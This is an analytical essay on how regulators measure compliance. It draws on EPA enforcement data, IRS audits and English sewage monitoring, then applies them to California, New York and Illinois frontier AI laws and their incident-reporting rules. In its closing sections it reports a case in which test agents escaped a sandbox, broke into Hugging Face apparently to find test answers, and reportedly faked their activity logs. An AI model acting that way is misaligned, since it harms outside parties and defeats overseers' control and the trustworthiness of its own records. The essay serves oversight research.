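In the year after President Trump's second inauguration, the Department of Justice filed 16 civil lawsuits against polluters on EPA's behalf, according to the Environmental Integrity Project. It had filed 67 in President Biden's first year, 86 in the first year of Trump's first term, and 127 in the first year of Obama's second term. Settlements also fell, from 112 under Biden to 40, and earlier administrations had started 33 of those 40 cases.

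Sellers and colleagues counted only eight new lawsuits. Their count differs from the Environmental Integrity Project's because they stopped at November 30 and used only EPA's database, which officials fill in with some delay, while the Project covered the full year and checked court records. Comparing one group's figure for 2025 with the other's for an earlier year would badly misstate the size of the decline.

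Inspections also fell, but by less. The counts below come from the annotated press release by Sellers and colleagues and cover January 21 to December 31 of each year.

| Inspection program | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pollution | 2,089 | 3,194 | 3,111 | −3% |
| Air pollution | 1,755 | 1,897 | 1,662 | −12% |
| Solid and hazardous waste | 2,055 | 1,627 | 1,410 | −13% |
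| Toxic substances | 1,430 | 1,284 | 834 | −35% |
| Lead paint (part of toxic substances) | 272 | 659 | 405 | −39% |

EPA describes the same period as a success. Its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) says the agency concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. It carried out 8,296 inspections, compared with 8,611 the year before and 9,462 in fiscal 2016. Jeffrey Hall, the head of enforcement, told Bloomberg Government (*EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*, 2026) that critics "have a preconceived narrative" and that his office aims to fix clear violations quickly rather than maximize penalties.

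Both accounts can be accurate because they count different things over different periods. Stoll and Fredrickson (2026) point out in *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* that EPA's fiscal year began on October 1, 2024, 112 days before Trump's first full day in office. EPA also counts the cases it concluded, most of which it settled itself without going to court. Only 49 of the 2,127 were court cases, the fewest in any year of the agency's ten-year table.

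Concluded cases also lag behind inspections. Sellers and colleagues traced 947 air pollution cases that EPA concluded in the administration's first year and found that 87% relied on inspections from before the inauguration. Any new administration inherits cases this way, so the figure is not evidence of neglect. But because of the lag, a regulator can report a record number of cases while cutting the inspections that would lead to later ones. The factory example leaves out this delay, which could hide a lapse in monitoring for a year or more.

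An agency can also raise its case count by pursuing violations that it can find without an inspection. In fiscal 2025, EPA concluded more than 300 cases under one rule, which requires water systems to submit an inventory of their pipes. A missing inventory, like a missing safety framework on a developer's website, is among the easiest violations to detect. EPA's total rose by only 276 cases from the year before. EPA doesn't say how many inventory cases it concluded in fiscal 2024, so they may not account for the whole increase. The Environmental Integrity Project found no increase in administrative cases over breaches of pollution limits or permit requirements at industrial sites.

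Nearly all of these figures are activity data, so they don't show whether more or fewer factories were breaking the law in 2025 than in 2024. EPA also reports how much pollution its cases required companies to reduce, treat or eliminate, which is closer to an outcome. That figure was 116 million pounds in fiscal 2025, down from 323 million the year before but up from 95 million in fiscal 2022. It is an estimate of what companies will do after a case, and it depends heavily on whether a few large cases end that year. In 2005 the EPA Office of Inspector General found that the agency had not verified that such estimated results took place.

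Even EPA's counts of its monitoring activities are hard to compare over time. The agency reported 14,020 activities in fiscal 2025, the second highest total in a decade. On-site inspections were 12% lower than in fiscal 2016, but off-site work, such as reviews of a company's records, had grown from 1,208 activities to 5,724. In fiscal 2020 the agency changed how it categorized off-site work, and the count jumped from 816 to 4,954 in a single year. The pandemic also kept inspectors at home that year, and the published totals don't separate new work from relabeled work.

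Weaker monitoring is not the main cause of the collapse in lawsuits. A lawsuit often takes a year or more to prepare, so a drop in inspections during 2025 could hardly have caused a drop in lawsuits in the same year. Lawsuits also fell far more than inspections did. By the count of Sellers and colleagues, new lawsuits fell by two-thirds from 2024, while inspections in the largest programs fell by 3% to 13%.

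The government also knew of many violators it didn't pursue. In January 2026 EPA's database listed 697 facilities with high-priority air violations dating back more than 34 months, and EPA or a state had taken formal enforcement action against only 12% of them in the previous year. For 3,001 facilities with long-standing water violations, the share was 2%. The Environmental Integrity Project, which collected these figures, warns that the database can be out of date, so some facilities may have fixed their problems.

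Policy and staffing explain more of the decline. In March 2025 EPA's enforcement office began requiring advance approval from a political appointee for any action that would "unduly burden" energy production. Thousands of experienced staff left EPA and the Department of Justice. A December memo told staff to prioritize helping companies comply over enforcement, but it came too late to explain most of the year's decline. Hall says this "compliance first" approach is working, though Bloomberg Government notes that it is too soon to measure the results. The agency will also find them hard to measure later without a compliance rate from before the change.

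### A measurement that stopped: random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) once had the kind of estimate of compliance that EPA lacks. From the 1960s it audited a random sample of tax returns every few years and checked them line by line. It did this mainly to estimate how much tax people failed to pay and to learn which features of a return predicted errors, which helped it choose targets for ordinary audits.

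The IRS's last round of compliance measurement covered returns for 1988. The agency planned a much larger round for 1994 returns but dropped it in 1995, when its budget was under pressure and critics in Congress objected to the burden on honest taxpayers. Ordinary audits then declined too. *IRS Audit Rates* (2001), by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported that the IRS audited 1.67% of individual returns in fiscal 1996 and 0.49% in fiscal 2000. It described the effect on compliance as unknown. The IRS had cut its main means of detecting noncompliance by about 70% while it had no current measure of compliance.

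The IRS restarted random audits with about 46,000 returns for 2001, under a new name, the National Research Program. To reduce the burden on taxpayers, examiners first checked records the agency already held and asked only about what those records didn't settle. The agency estimated that taxpayers had failed to pay on time about 16% of the tax they owed for that year. This was within the range of its older estimates, so the gap in measurement doesn't seem to have hidden a collapse in compliance. But the two samples were 13 years apart, and the agency couldn't determine whether compliance had worsened and recovered in between or barely changed.

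The results also suggest why compliance held up. Taxpayers misreported only about 1% of wages, which employers report to the IRS and withhold tax from. They misreported more than half of the income that no third party reports, such as the earnings of many small businesses. The two kinds of income differ in other ways, and a shop's profits are easier to misstate by accident than a salary. Still, the pattern fits the view that most taxpayers were closely monitored through their employers and banks even while the audits lapsed. AI developers have no equivalent of an employer that reports on them automatically, so a lapse in direct monitoring would probably matter more.

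### A measurement that started: storm sewage in England

In England, by contrast, sewage releases went largely unmeasured for a long time. Many English sewers carry both sewage and rainwater. To stop them backing up into homes in heavy rain, water companies may release the mixture into rivers and the sea through about 14,500 storm overflows. In 2010, fewer than one overflow in ten had a monitor. The government asked companies in 2013 to monitor most overflows, and by the end of 2023 the companies had installed monitors on all of them.

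According to the Environment Agency, which regulates water pollution in England, recorded discharges rose from about 100,000 hours in 2016 to about 2.7 million hours in 2021. The total rose largely because the number of monitored overflows grew from under 1,000 to over 12,000, but opposition politicians cited it as a huge increase in pollution. The increase per monitored overflow was closer to twofold, and even that is not a reliable trend, because the companies hadn't chosen the first sites at random.

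The discharge count became easier to interpret once nearly every overflow had a monitor. Companies reported about 301,000 discharges in 2022 and 464,000 in 2023, but 2022 was dry and 2023 was very wet, so the increase doesn't show that the companies became more careless. The monitors also record only when a discharge starts and stops, not how much sewage it contains or what harm it does.

Better measurement did lead to enforcement. After the Environment Agency asked water companies to fit new monitors at their treatment works, several admitted that some works might be releasing sewage illegally. In November 2021 the agency and Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, opened investigations into more than 2,000 works. Ofwat later fined Thames Water £104.5 million over its handling of wastewater. But the monitors can't show how much sewage companies released in earlier decades, so no one can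 say for certain whether the problem grew or had always been this bad.

Regulators of AI should expect the same confusion. Under the new state laws, the number of incident reports will probably rise as more developers learn what to report, whether or not their models are becoming more dangerous. The first years of data will be of little use as a baseline unless officials also record how many developers and agent runs the data cover. Data collection can also be interrupted, for example if a developer withdraws the access it voluntarily gave to outside testers.

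### Unmeasured drift and two related ideas

In each of these cases, conduct could have changed without anyone noticing. Unmeasured drift is a gradual shift in conduct or risk away from what a rule assumed, which no one records because no one is measuring it. It can happen without bad faith or even a violation. The term is not established, and it is easy to confuse with two established terms.

In a 2004 article on the American welfare state, the political scientist Jacob Hacker described policy drift, in which a policy's effects change because the world around it has changed while its text stays the same. The federal minimum wage is a common example. It rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009, and inflation then reduced what it could buy, which everyone could follow in published statistics. Hacker asked why legislators fail to update such policies, and he stressed that opponents often block the update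 on purpose because this is easier than repealing the program.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the concept of the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). After several flights before the disaster, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, though the design didn't allow for such damage. But the shuttle came back safely each time, and the engineers and managers gradually loosened their standard for what counted as a problem until they treated the damage as an acceptable risk. They did this even though they had measured the damage, recorded it and discussed it in formal reviews.

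Suppose an AI developer's safety framework requires an employee to review every change an AI agent makes to the company's software. When the company writes the framework, reviewers spend about ten minutes on each change. A year later, the agents make twenty times as many changes, and reviewers spend thirty seconds on each. The company still follows the framework as written, but the reviews no longer provide the protection the company expected from them.

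If nobody logged the review times, this is unmeasured drift, and the remedy is to start logging them. If managers saw the times fall every month and grew comfortable because nothing had gone wrong, this is normalization of deviance. More data would not help much, and the company would need a limit set in advance or an outsider with the authority to object. If legislators knew that thirty-second reviews had become normal across the industry but couldn't agree on a stricter law, this is policy drift, and only a change in the law would fix it.

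The three can also follow one another. A company may start logging review times only after they have fallen to thirty seconds. With no earlier figure for comparison, its managers may assume thirty seconds is normal.

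## Deciding whom to cover and what they must report routinely

A regulator has to decide beforehand which companies must keep records and what the records must contain, because it can't get last year's review times from a company if nobody logged them. California, New York and Illinois used the same two thresholds to choose nearly the same companies, but they were much vaguer about the records.

### The compute and revenue thresholds

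All three states define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For a standard model, engineers estimate training compute as roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Later training also counts, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold too.

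The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, cover a company once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, which may be months before it has a product. A covered company is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner) together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

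The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risk from internal use of their models. The main penalty clause applies only to large developers, so it is unclear what consequences smaller developers would face for ignoring their duties.

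The revenue test spares small companies, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing. Investment isn't revenue, so the start-up is not a large developer. If it uses the model only for its own research, it has no release to disclose either, so it would have to report to the state only after a critical safety incident.

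Compute is a better guide, though it misses models that reach the same ability with less training. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take an eighth of that in 2029, far below the state threshold. The definition also doesn't mention the compute a developer spends on a larger model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one. It leaves out the compute a model uses while it works, too, which can raise its effective abilities far beyond what its training compute suggests, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out.

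A lower threshold would cover more of these models, along with many ordinary ones. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Even at 10^26, the number of covered models will probably grow quickly. Mondaq says only a handful exceed that threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, many of them may be well behind the frontier.

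Someone therefore has to keep adjusting the thresholds. An early version of California's bill would have let the Attorney General do this by regulation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed that power in response to the bill's opponents, and also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027. This exposes the law to policy drift, since the thresholds stay where they are unless legislators act.

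The department must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. If coverage depends on compute, companies can tell in advance because they budget for it before a run begins, but coverage is harder to verify because outsiders usually have to estimate the compute used.

### Registration

A regulator that sets a threshold still needs to know which companies have crossed it. New York therefore forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Developers must file the statement through the state's portal by January 1, 2027, and renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

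The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts who must answer the regulator's questions. The statute doesn't list models, training compute or internal uses among the required items. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the regulator could probably ask for a list of models without new legislation.

A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, National Law Review reports. Over a year this comes to $365,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every six and a half hours. The Attorney General might also treat a missing statement as a failure to send a required document, which carries much larger penalties. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work, according to The Paypers.

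California doesn't require AI developers to register. A developer identifies itself by publishing a framework or filing a report, and if it does neither, the state can't easily tell whether it is breaking the law or falls below the law's thresholds. Illinois requires disclosure statements from 2027 and lets its emergency management agency publish a list of compliant large developers, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. A public list would help because competitors, customers and former employees could notice which developers are missing.

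### What developers must publish and file

The safety framework is the main public document. California and New York require large developers to cover the same ten topics, among them how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage risk from internal use. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* lists the same topics for Illinois, where the duty starts in 2028. New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California asks only how they "approach" it. None of the three laws sets the level of risk that a developer may accept.

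The model report comes with each release. Its basic part gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, and the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A customer could find most of this in the product's manual. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

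The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are the only routine filings devoted to what happens inside the company. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the official guidance from California's emergency office (Cal OES), directs developers to submit them through a secure portal. A California developer can replace the default quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the state, while in New York the state's office must agree to the change.

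In the EU, a developer files a detailed model report when it puts a model on the market, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Charnock and colleagues note that under the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, this report must also describe how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. The EU thus asks directly about internal use, but mostly at release.

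| Item | California | New York | Illinois | EU | Type of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public, from 2028 | Required | Plans, not measurements |
| Basic model report | Public, at release | Public, at release | Public, at release | Part of the model report | Product description |
| Risk assessment results | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary | Part of the model report | Test results, which forecast outcomes |
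| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary, quarterly by default | Confidential summary, quarterly by default | Regular summary to the state | Description of uses in the model report | Mostly forecasts |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state | Report to the state | Report | Outcome data |

Incident reports are the only item in the table that consists of outcome data, and they cover only the most serious events. A developer could comply with every other duty without telling anyone how often its agents exceeded their instructions.

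The Illinois column is less certain than the others because lawyers disagree about when some duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine says the whistleblower rules take effect in 2027, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028 for those rules, as well as for model reports and incident reports.

### Why internal deployment is the largest gap

Outsiders can't test or complain about a model that only the developer's staff can use. Kwon and Casper argue that this creates a circular problem, because a regulator needs information to oversee internal use but can get it only through oversight.

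Internal models can also be more dangerous than released ones. According to Kwon and Casper, developers often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request because they lack the usual training to refuse harmful ones. An internal agent may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, so a failure may affect the next generation of models as well as the current task.

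The state laws cover internal use only loosely. A developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but no statute defines that word. The laws also don't specify which changes to an internal model require a new report between quarterly filings. New York's guidance asks developers to file each summary within 30 days of the quarter's end. If a developer starts using a new model internally on January 2, the state may first read about it on April 30, almost four months later. By then the developer may have retrained the model several times, because an internal system has no release dates or customers who depend on a stable version.

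The developer eventually provides a summary of its conclusions, without the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as they come in, and with drug companies, which must submit trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale. They also examine a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would let officials demand code, data and models. Its enforcement provisions apply only when a developer releases a system, and officials would have to know which company to ask.

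The gap closes partly, though late, when the developer releases a model, because the model report then has to summarize its risks. But the report describes the version customers get, and the internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. If a company never releases a model, the quarterly summary may be all a state ever receives about it. Kwon and Casper analyze legal texts rather than cases of harm, so their work shows where oversight is weak but not how much damage the weakness has caused.

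### What developers could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues tried to specify what the laws leave open. They start by defining an internally deployed model broadly, as any model that does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use it too. Kwon and Casper count only models that a company keeps to itself. Under that narrower definition, a developer could release a model to a few customers and stop reporting on the thousands of copies it uses for its own research.

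Their list has four parts:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal model relates to public ones, where its abilities differ, how it scores on a few tests of AI research skill, and what share of the computing for internal AI work goes to internally deployed models.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, whether they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
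- **Safety measures:** which safeguards and monitors are in place, whether the developer has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behavior.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company prohibits, which worrying behaviors it watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them.

The share of changes that an expert reviews is especially useful because it would fall if agents made so many changes that some went through without review. It wouldn't show the shrinking review times in the earlier example, though, so the regulator would also need the typical review time.

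Companies have reasons to keep some of this private. The computing figures could show competitors that a new model is coming, and news that a rival has moved more computing to internal research might push others to do the same. Details of a monitoring system could help people or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that a company's reputation could still suffer if a regulator dislikes what it reads.

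The list's more important weakness for monitoring is that developers would report which bad behaviors they watch for, but not how often they saw them. Nearly everything on it is therefore input data, activity data or a forecast. A regulator could receive every item and still not know whether unauthorized actions were becoming more common.

### Why a count needs a denominator

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That is a rate of about 8%. The simple margin-of-error formula used for the factory inspections is unreliable when the count is this small. A better choice is the Wilson interval, which for a rate r in n runs is

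(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives a range of roughly 4% to 14%, if the runs were independent of one another.

The figure was measured in tests with safeguards switched off, so multiplying it by the number of agents in use would not reliably estimate how many misbehave. But because AISI's result includes the number of runs, another tester could repeat the test on a later model and compare the results.

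A report of zero problems should also state the number of runs. If none of n runs shows a problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Zero problems in 122 runs would be consistent with a rate of 2.5%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without a problem. Pre-release tests rarely include that many runs, but records of daily use could.

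Counting unauthorized actions per hour instead of per run can change which developer looks worse. Suppose one developer's agents work for ten minutes at a time and record 5 unauthorized actions in 10,000 runs. A second developer's agents work for ten hours at a time and record 50 in 10,000 runs. Per run, the second developer looks ten times worse. But per 1,000 hours of work, it has 0.5 unauthorized actions and the first developer has 3. The hourly rate is fairer for comparing how reliably the agents behave, and the rate per run is more useful to a manager deciding whether to start another task. A regulator should ask for both the number of runs and the total hours worked. It also needs to know how many runs the developer checked and whether the developer chose them at random.

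A regulator could cover most of this with six indicators. It can take the incident definitions from the October 2026 federal guidance on control incidents and near-misses. The indicators for human review and internal computing are adapted from Charnock and colleagues.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Source | Type of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control incidents | Control incidents in checked runs | Checked runs, and hours of agent work in them | Agent logs and incident files | Outcome |
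| Near-misses | Near-misses in checked runs | Checked runs, and hours of agent work in them | Agent logs and incident files | Outcome, as an early warning |
| Monitoring coverage | Runs that a person or automated monitor checked | All internal agent runs | Agent logs | Activity |
| Human review | Changes to the training process that an expert reviewed | All changes to the training process | Code review system | Activity |
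| Internal computing | Computing that internally deployed models use | All computing for internal AI work | Data center accounts | Input |
| Current assessments | Internally used models with a risk assessment less than 90 days old | All internally used models | Model inventory and assessment files | Activity |

Each figure should come with the length of the reporting period and a note of any change in method. Otherwise relabeled work would look like new work to the regulator, as it does in EPA's figures.

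New York could probably require these indicators by regulation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the Department of Financial Services may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", provided they serve safety and transparency. Indicators from just one state would be useful, because the same few developers operate in all three states.

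### How outsiders use published commitments

Published frameworks contain no outcome data, but they let people outside government compare what a company promised with what it appears to have done. The first prominent attempt to do this under California's law came about five weeks after the law took effect.

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. The group said the framework required special safeguards to keep models in this category from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not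 appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework required these safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

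The dispute then turned to evidence that only OpenAI held. The company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It made that argument from public information and couldn't examine OpenAI's internal tests.

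The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors often have good reason for such silence. But it meant that other developers, who might have wanted to adopt a reading similar to OpenAI's, did not know whether the state accepted that reading.

Nobody could have made the allegation so precisely without a published framework and model report. The case therefore supports mandatory publication even if OpenAI was right. It also shows the value of clear wording. If a developer stated in its framework which test score triggers which safeguard, and published the score in its model report, outsiders could work out for themselves which safeguards the framework required. But a developer that expects such checks may prefer vaguer language, and the state laws don't forbid it.

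### The burden on companies and the incentive not to test

The existing duties are probably light for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers can include the model report in documents they already publish, and one framework can cover the same ten topics for all three states. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed New York's decision to align its law largely with California's. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. This support is weak evidence that the duties are light, since a large company may also favor rules that its smaller rivals would find harder to meet.

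The proposed indicators would cost more, mainly because people have to decide which events count as incidents. Suppose an automated monitor checks 100,000 runs in a quarter and flags 1% of them, and an employee needs 15 minutes to classify each flagged run. That takes 250 hours, or about half of one employee's time that quarter. At 10 million runs, it would take nearly 50 employees. But a developer that large could check a random sample, because the precision of an estimated rate depends far more on the size of the sample than on the total number of runs. Repeated testing may be a heavier burden. Charnock and colleagues say that complex tests of AI agents are difficult to run reliably and need a lot of computing, and suggest repeating them every 90 days or at each major update, whichever comes first.

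A more serious problem is that reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for risks. California and New York require developers to summarize "any assessment" of risk from internal use. Neither state specifies how many assessments a developer must do, so a developer can reduce what it has to report by doing fewer of them.

Suppose an optional test costs a developer $200,000, and the developer expects it to save $400,000 by finding problems early. The test has a 10% chance of an alarming result, which would cost the developer another $1 million in repairs and delay. The expected cost of testing is $300,000, so the developer runs the test. If the developer must also report the result, and expects the regulator's reaction to raise the cost of an alarming result to $5 million, the expected cost of testing becomes $700,000. The developer then skips the test, even though the public might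 have gained far more from it than the company would have lost.

Some parts of the laws weaken this incentive. A large developer must follow its own framework, so it can't lawfully skip a test it promised there. The summaries are confidential, which limits the damage an alarming result can do to the developer. Developers also need many of these tests to build products that work. The incentive is therefore strongest when a developer is deciding how much to promise, and when it is considering a test that it hasn't promised and doesn't need commercially. The laws are too new for anyone to know how developers respond.

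Regulators can reduce the incentive to avoid looking for problems by requiring certain assessments on a fixed schedule, whatever the developer expects to find. They can avoid treating a higher incident count as a violation in itself, because doing so would penalize the companies that monitor most carefully. Requiring developers to report how many of their internally used models have current assessments would also help. Under present laws, a developer with eight such models and no recent tests would have nothing to summarize, but this requirement would make it disclose that none of the eight had a current assessment.

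## Deciding which incidents must be reported

Incident reports are the only outcome data that the state laws require, so it matters which events count as incidents. The first serious test of the reporting requirement came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

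### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to July 11–13. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

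OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. Its researchers had switched off the safety filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no access to the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only inside the test. At least one of the models had not been released.

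### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The copy of California's statute in AGORA lists four categories:

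1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the parameters that make up the model) without authorization, or changes or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury."
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
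3. A developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury."
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign government copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition. It also would not have to report an agent that did $900 million in damage without injuring or deceiving anyone. Arnold and Llerena object that the government learns little from reports under a law with such a high threshold, since officials would hear about 50 deaths without a report from the developer.

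### Whether the breach qualified

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined it in July, one element at a time.

They thought the agents may have used deception, because they bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The evidence for deception grew in late August, when outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

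The breach began during an OpenAI evaluation, and KQED concluded that the law expressly excludes evaluations of that kind. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, whereas OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute's wording better, so the breach arguably meets this element.

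They found the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and the breach fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. One could argue that the element was met because the statute lists cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents had just done both. But the list describes conduct that could cause a catastrophe, and the developer would still have to judge whether the breach had made harm on that scale more likely.

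A company must report an incident only if every element is met, so a duty to report is less likely than any single element. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the deception element is met, 80% for the evaluation element and 30% for the risk element. If these judgments are independent, the chance that the company must report is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 17%. A cautious company may report anyway, but one that would rather not has a respectable legal argument for staying silent.

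California's officials agreed with that hypothetical lawyer. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The investigators published their finding on the faked logs about two weeks later, so there was less public evidence of deception when he spoke.

A spokesperson for Snow's agency told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." This is reasonable, since an office concerned with catastrophic AI risk would gain little from a report that criminals had stolen a developer's payroll records. But in July the intruders were the developer's own models, which is much closer to what the law was written to cover.

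The state learned of the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. A lack of reports to the emergency office doesn't show whether developers are complying, because the trigger is so narrow that a developer could have had several serious breaches and complied without reporting any.

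### A trigger that requires the answer in advance

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the duty to report under the fourth category begins too late. A developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event points to greater danger, until someone has investigated. An incident report is meant to start that investigation, but the fourth category requires one only after the developer has established these facts.

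California's reporting form has the same problem. It asks for the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Someone who has seen something alarming but can't yet explain it would struggle to give those reasons. The law lets developers amend a report when they learn more, but that helps only after they have decided to file one.

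Public health law deals with the same uncertainty by requiring reports of suspected cases. In England, for example, a doctor who suspects measles must notify the authorities without waiting for a laboratory to confirm it. Many of these suspicions turn out to be wrong, but the authorities accept this because a patient could infect others while they waited for confirmation.

California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so in principle Hugging Face could have filed a report. But a victim can see only what happened on its own machines, so Hugging Face had no way of knowing on July 16 whether an agent had deceived OpenAI. The emergency office must review reports from developers, but it doesn't have to review those from the public.

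The narrow definition will also affect the state's statistics. From 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If it reports zero incidents for 2026, a reader might conclude that nothing serious happened that year, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But the law's yearly review covers only the thresholds for models and developers, so nobody has a duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

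### Deadlines and what starts the clock

A California developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. In New York and Illinois, the deadline will be 72 hours. If a California developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

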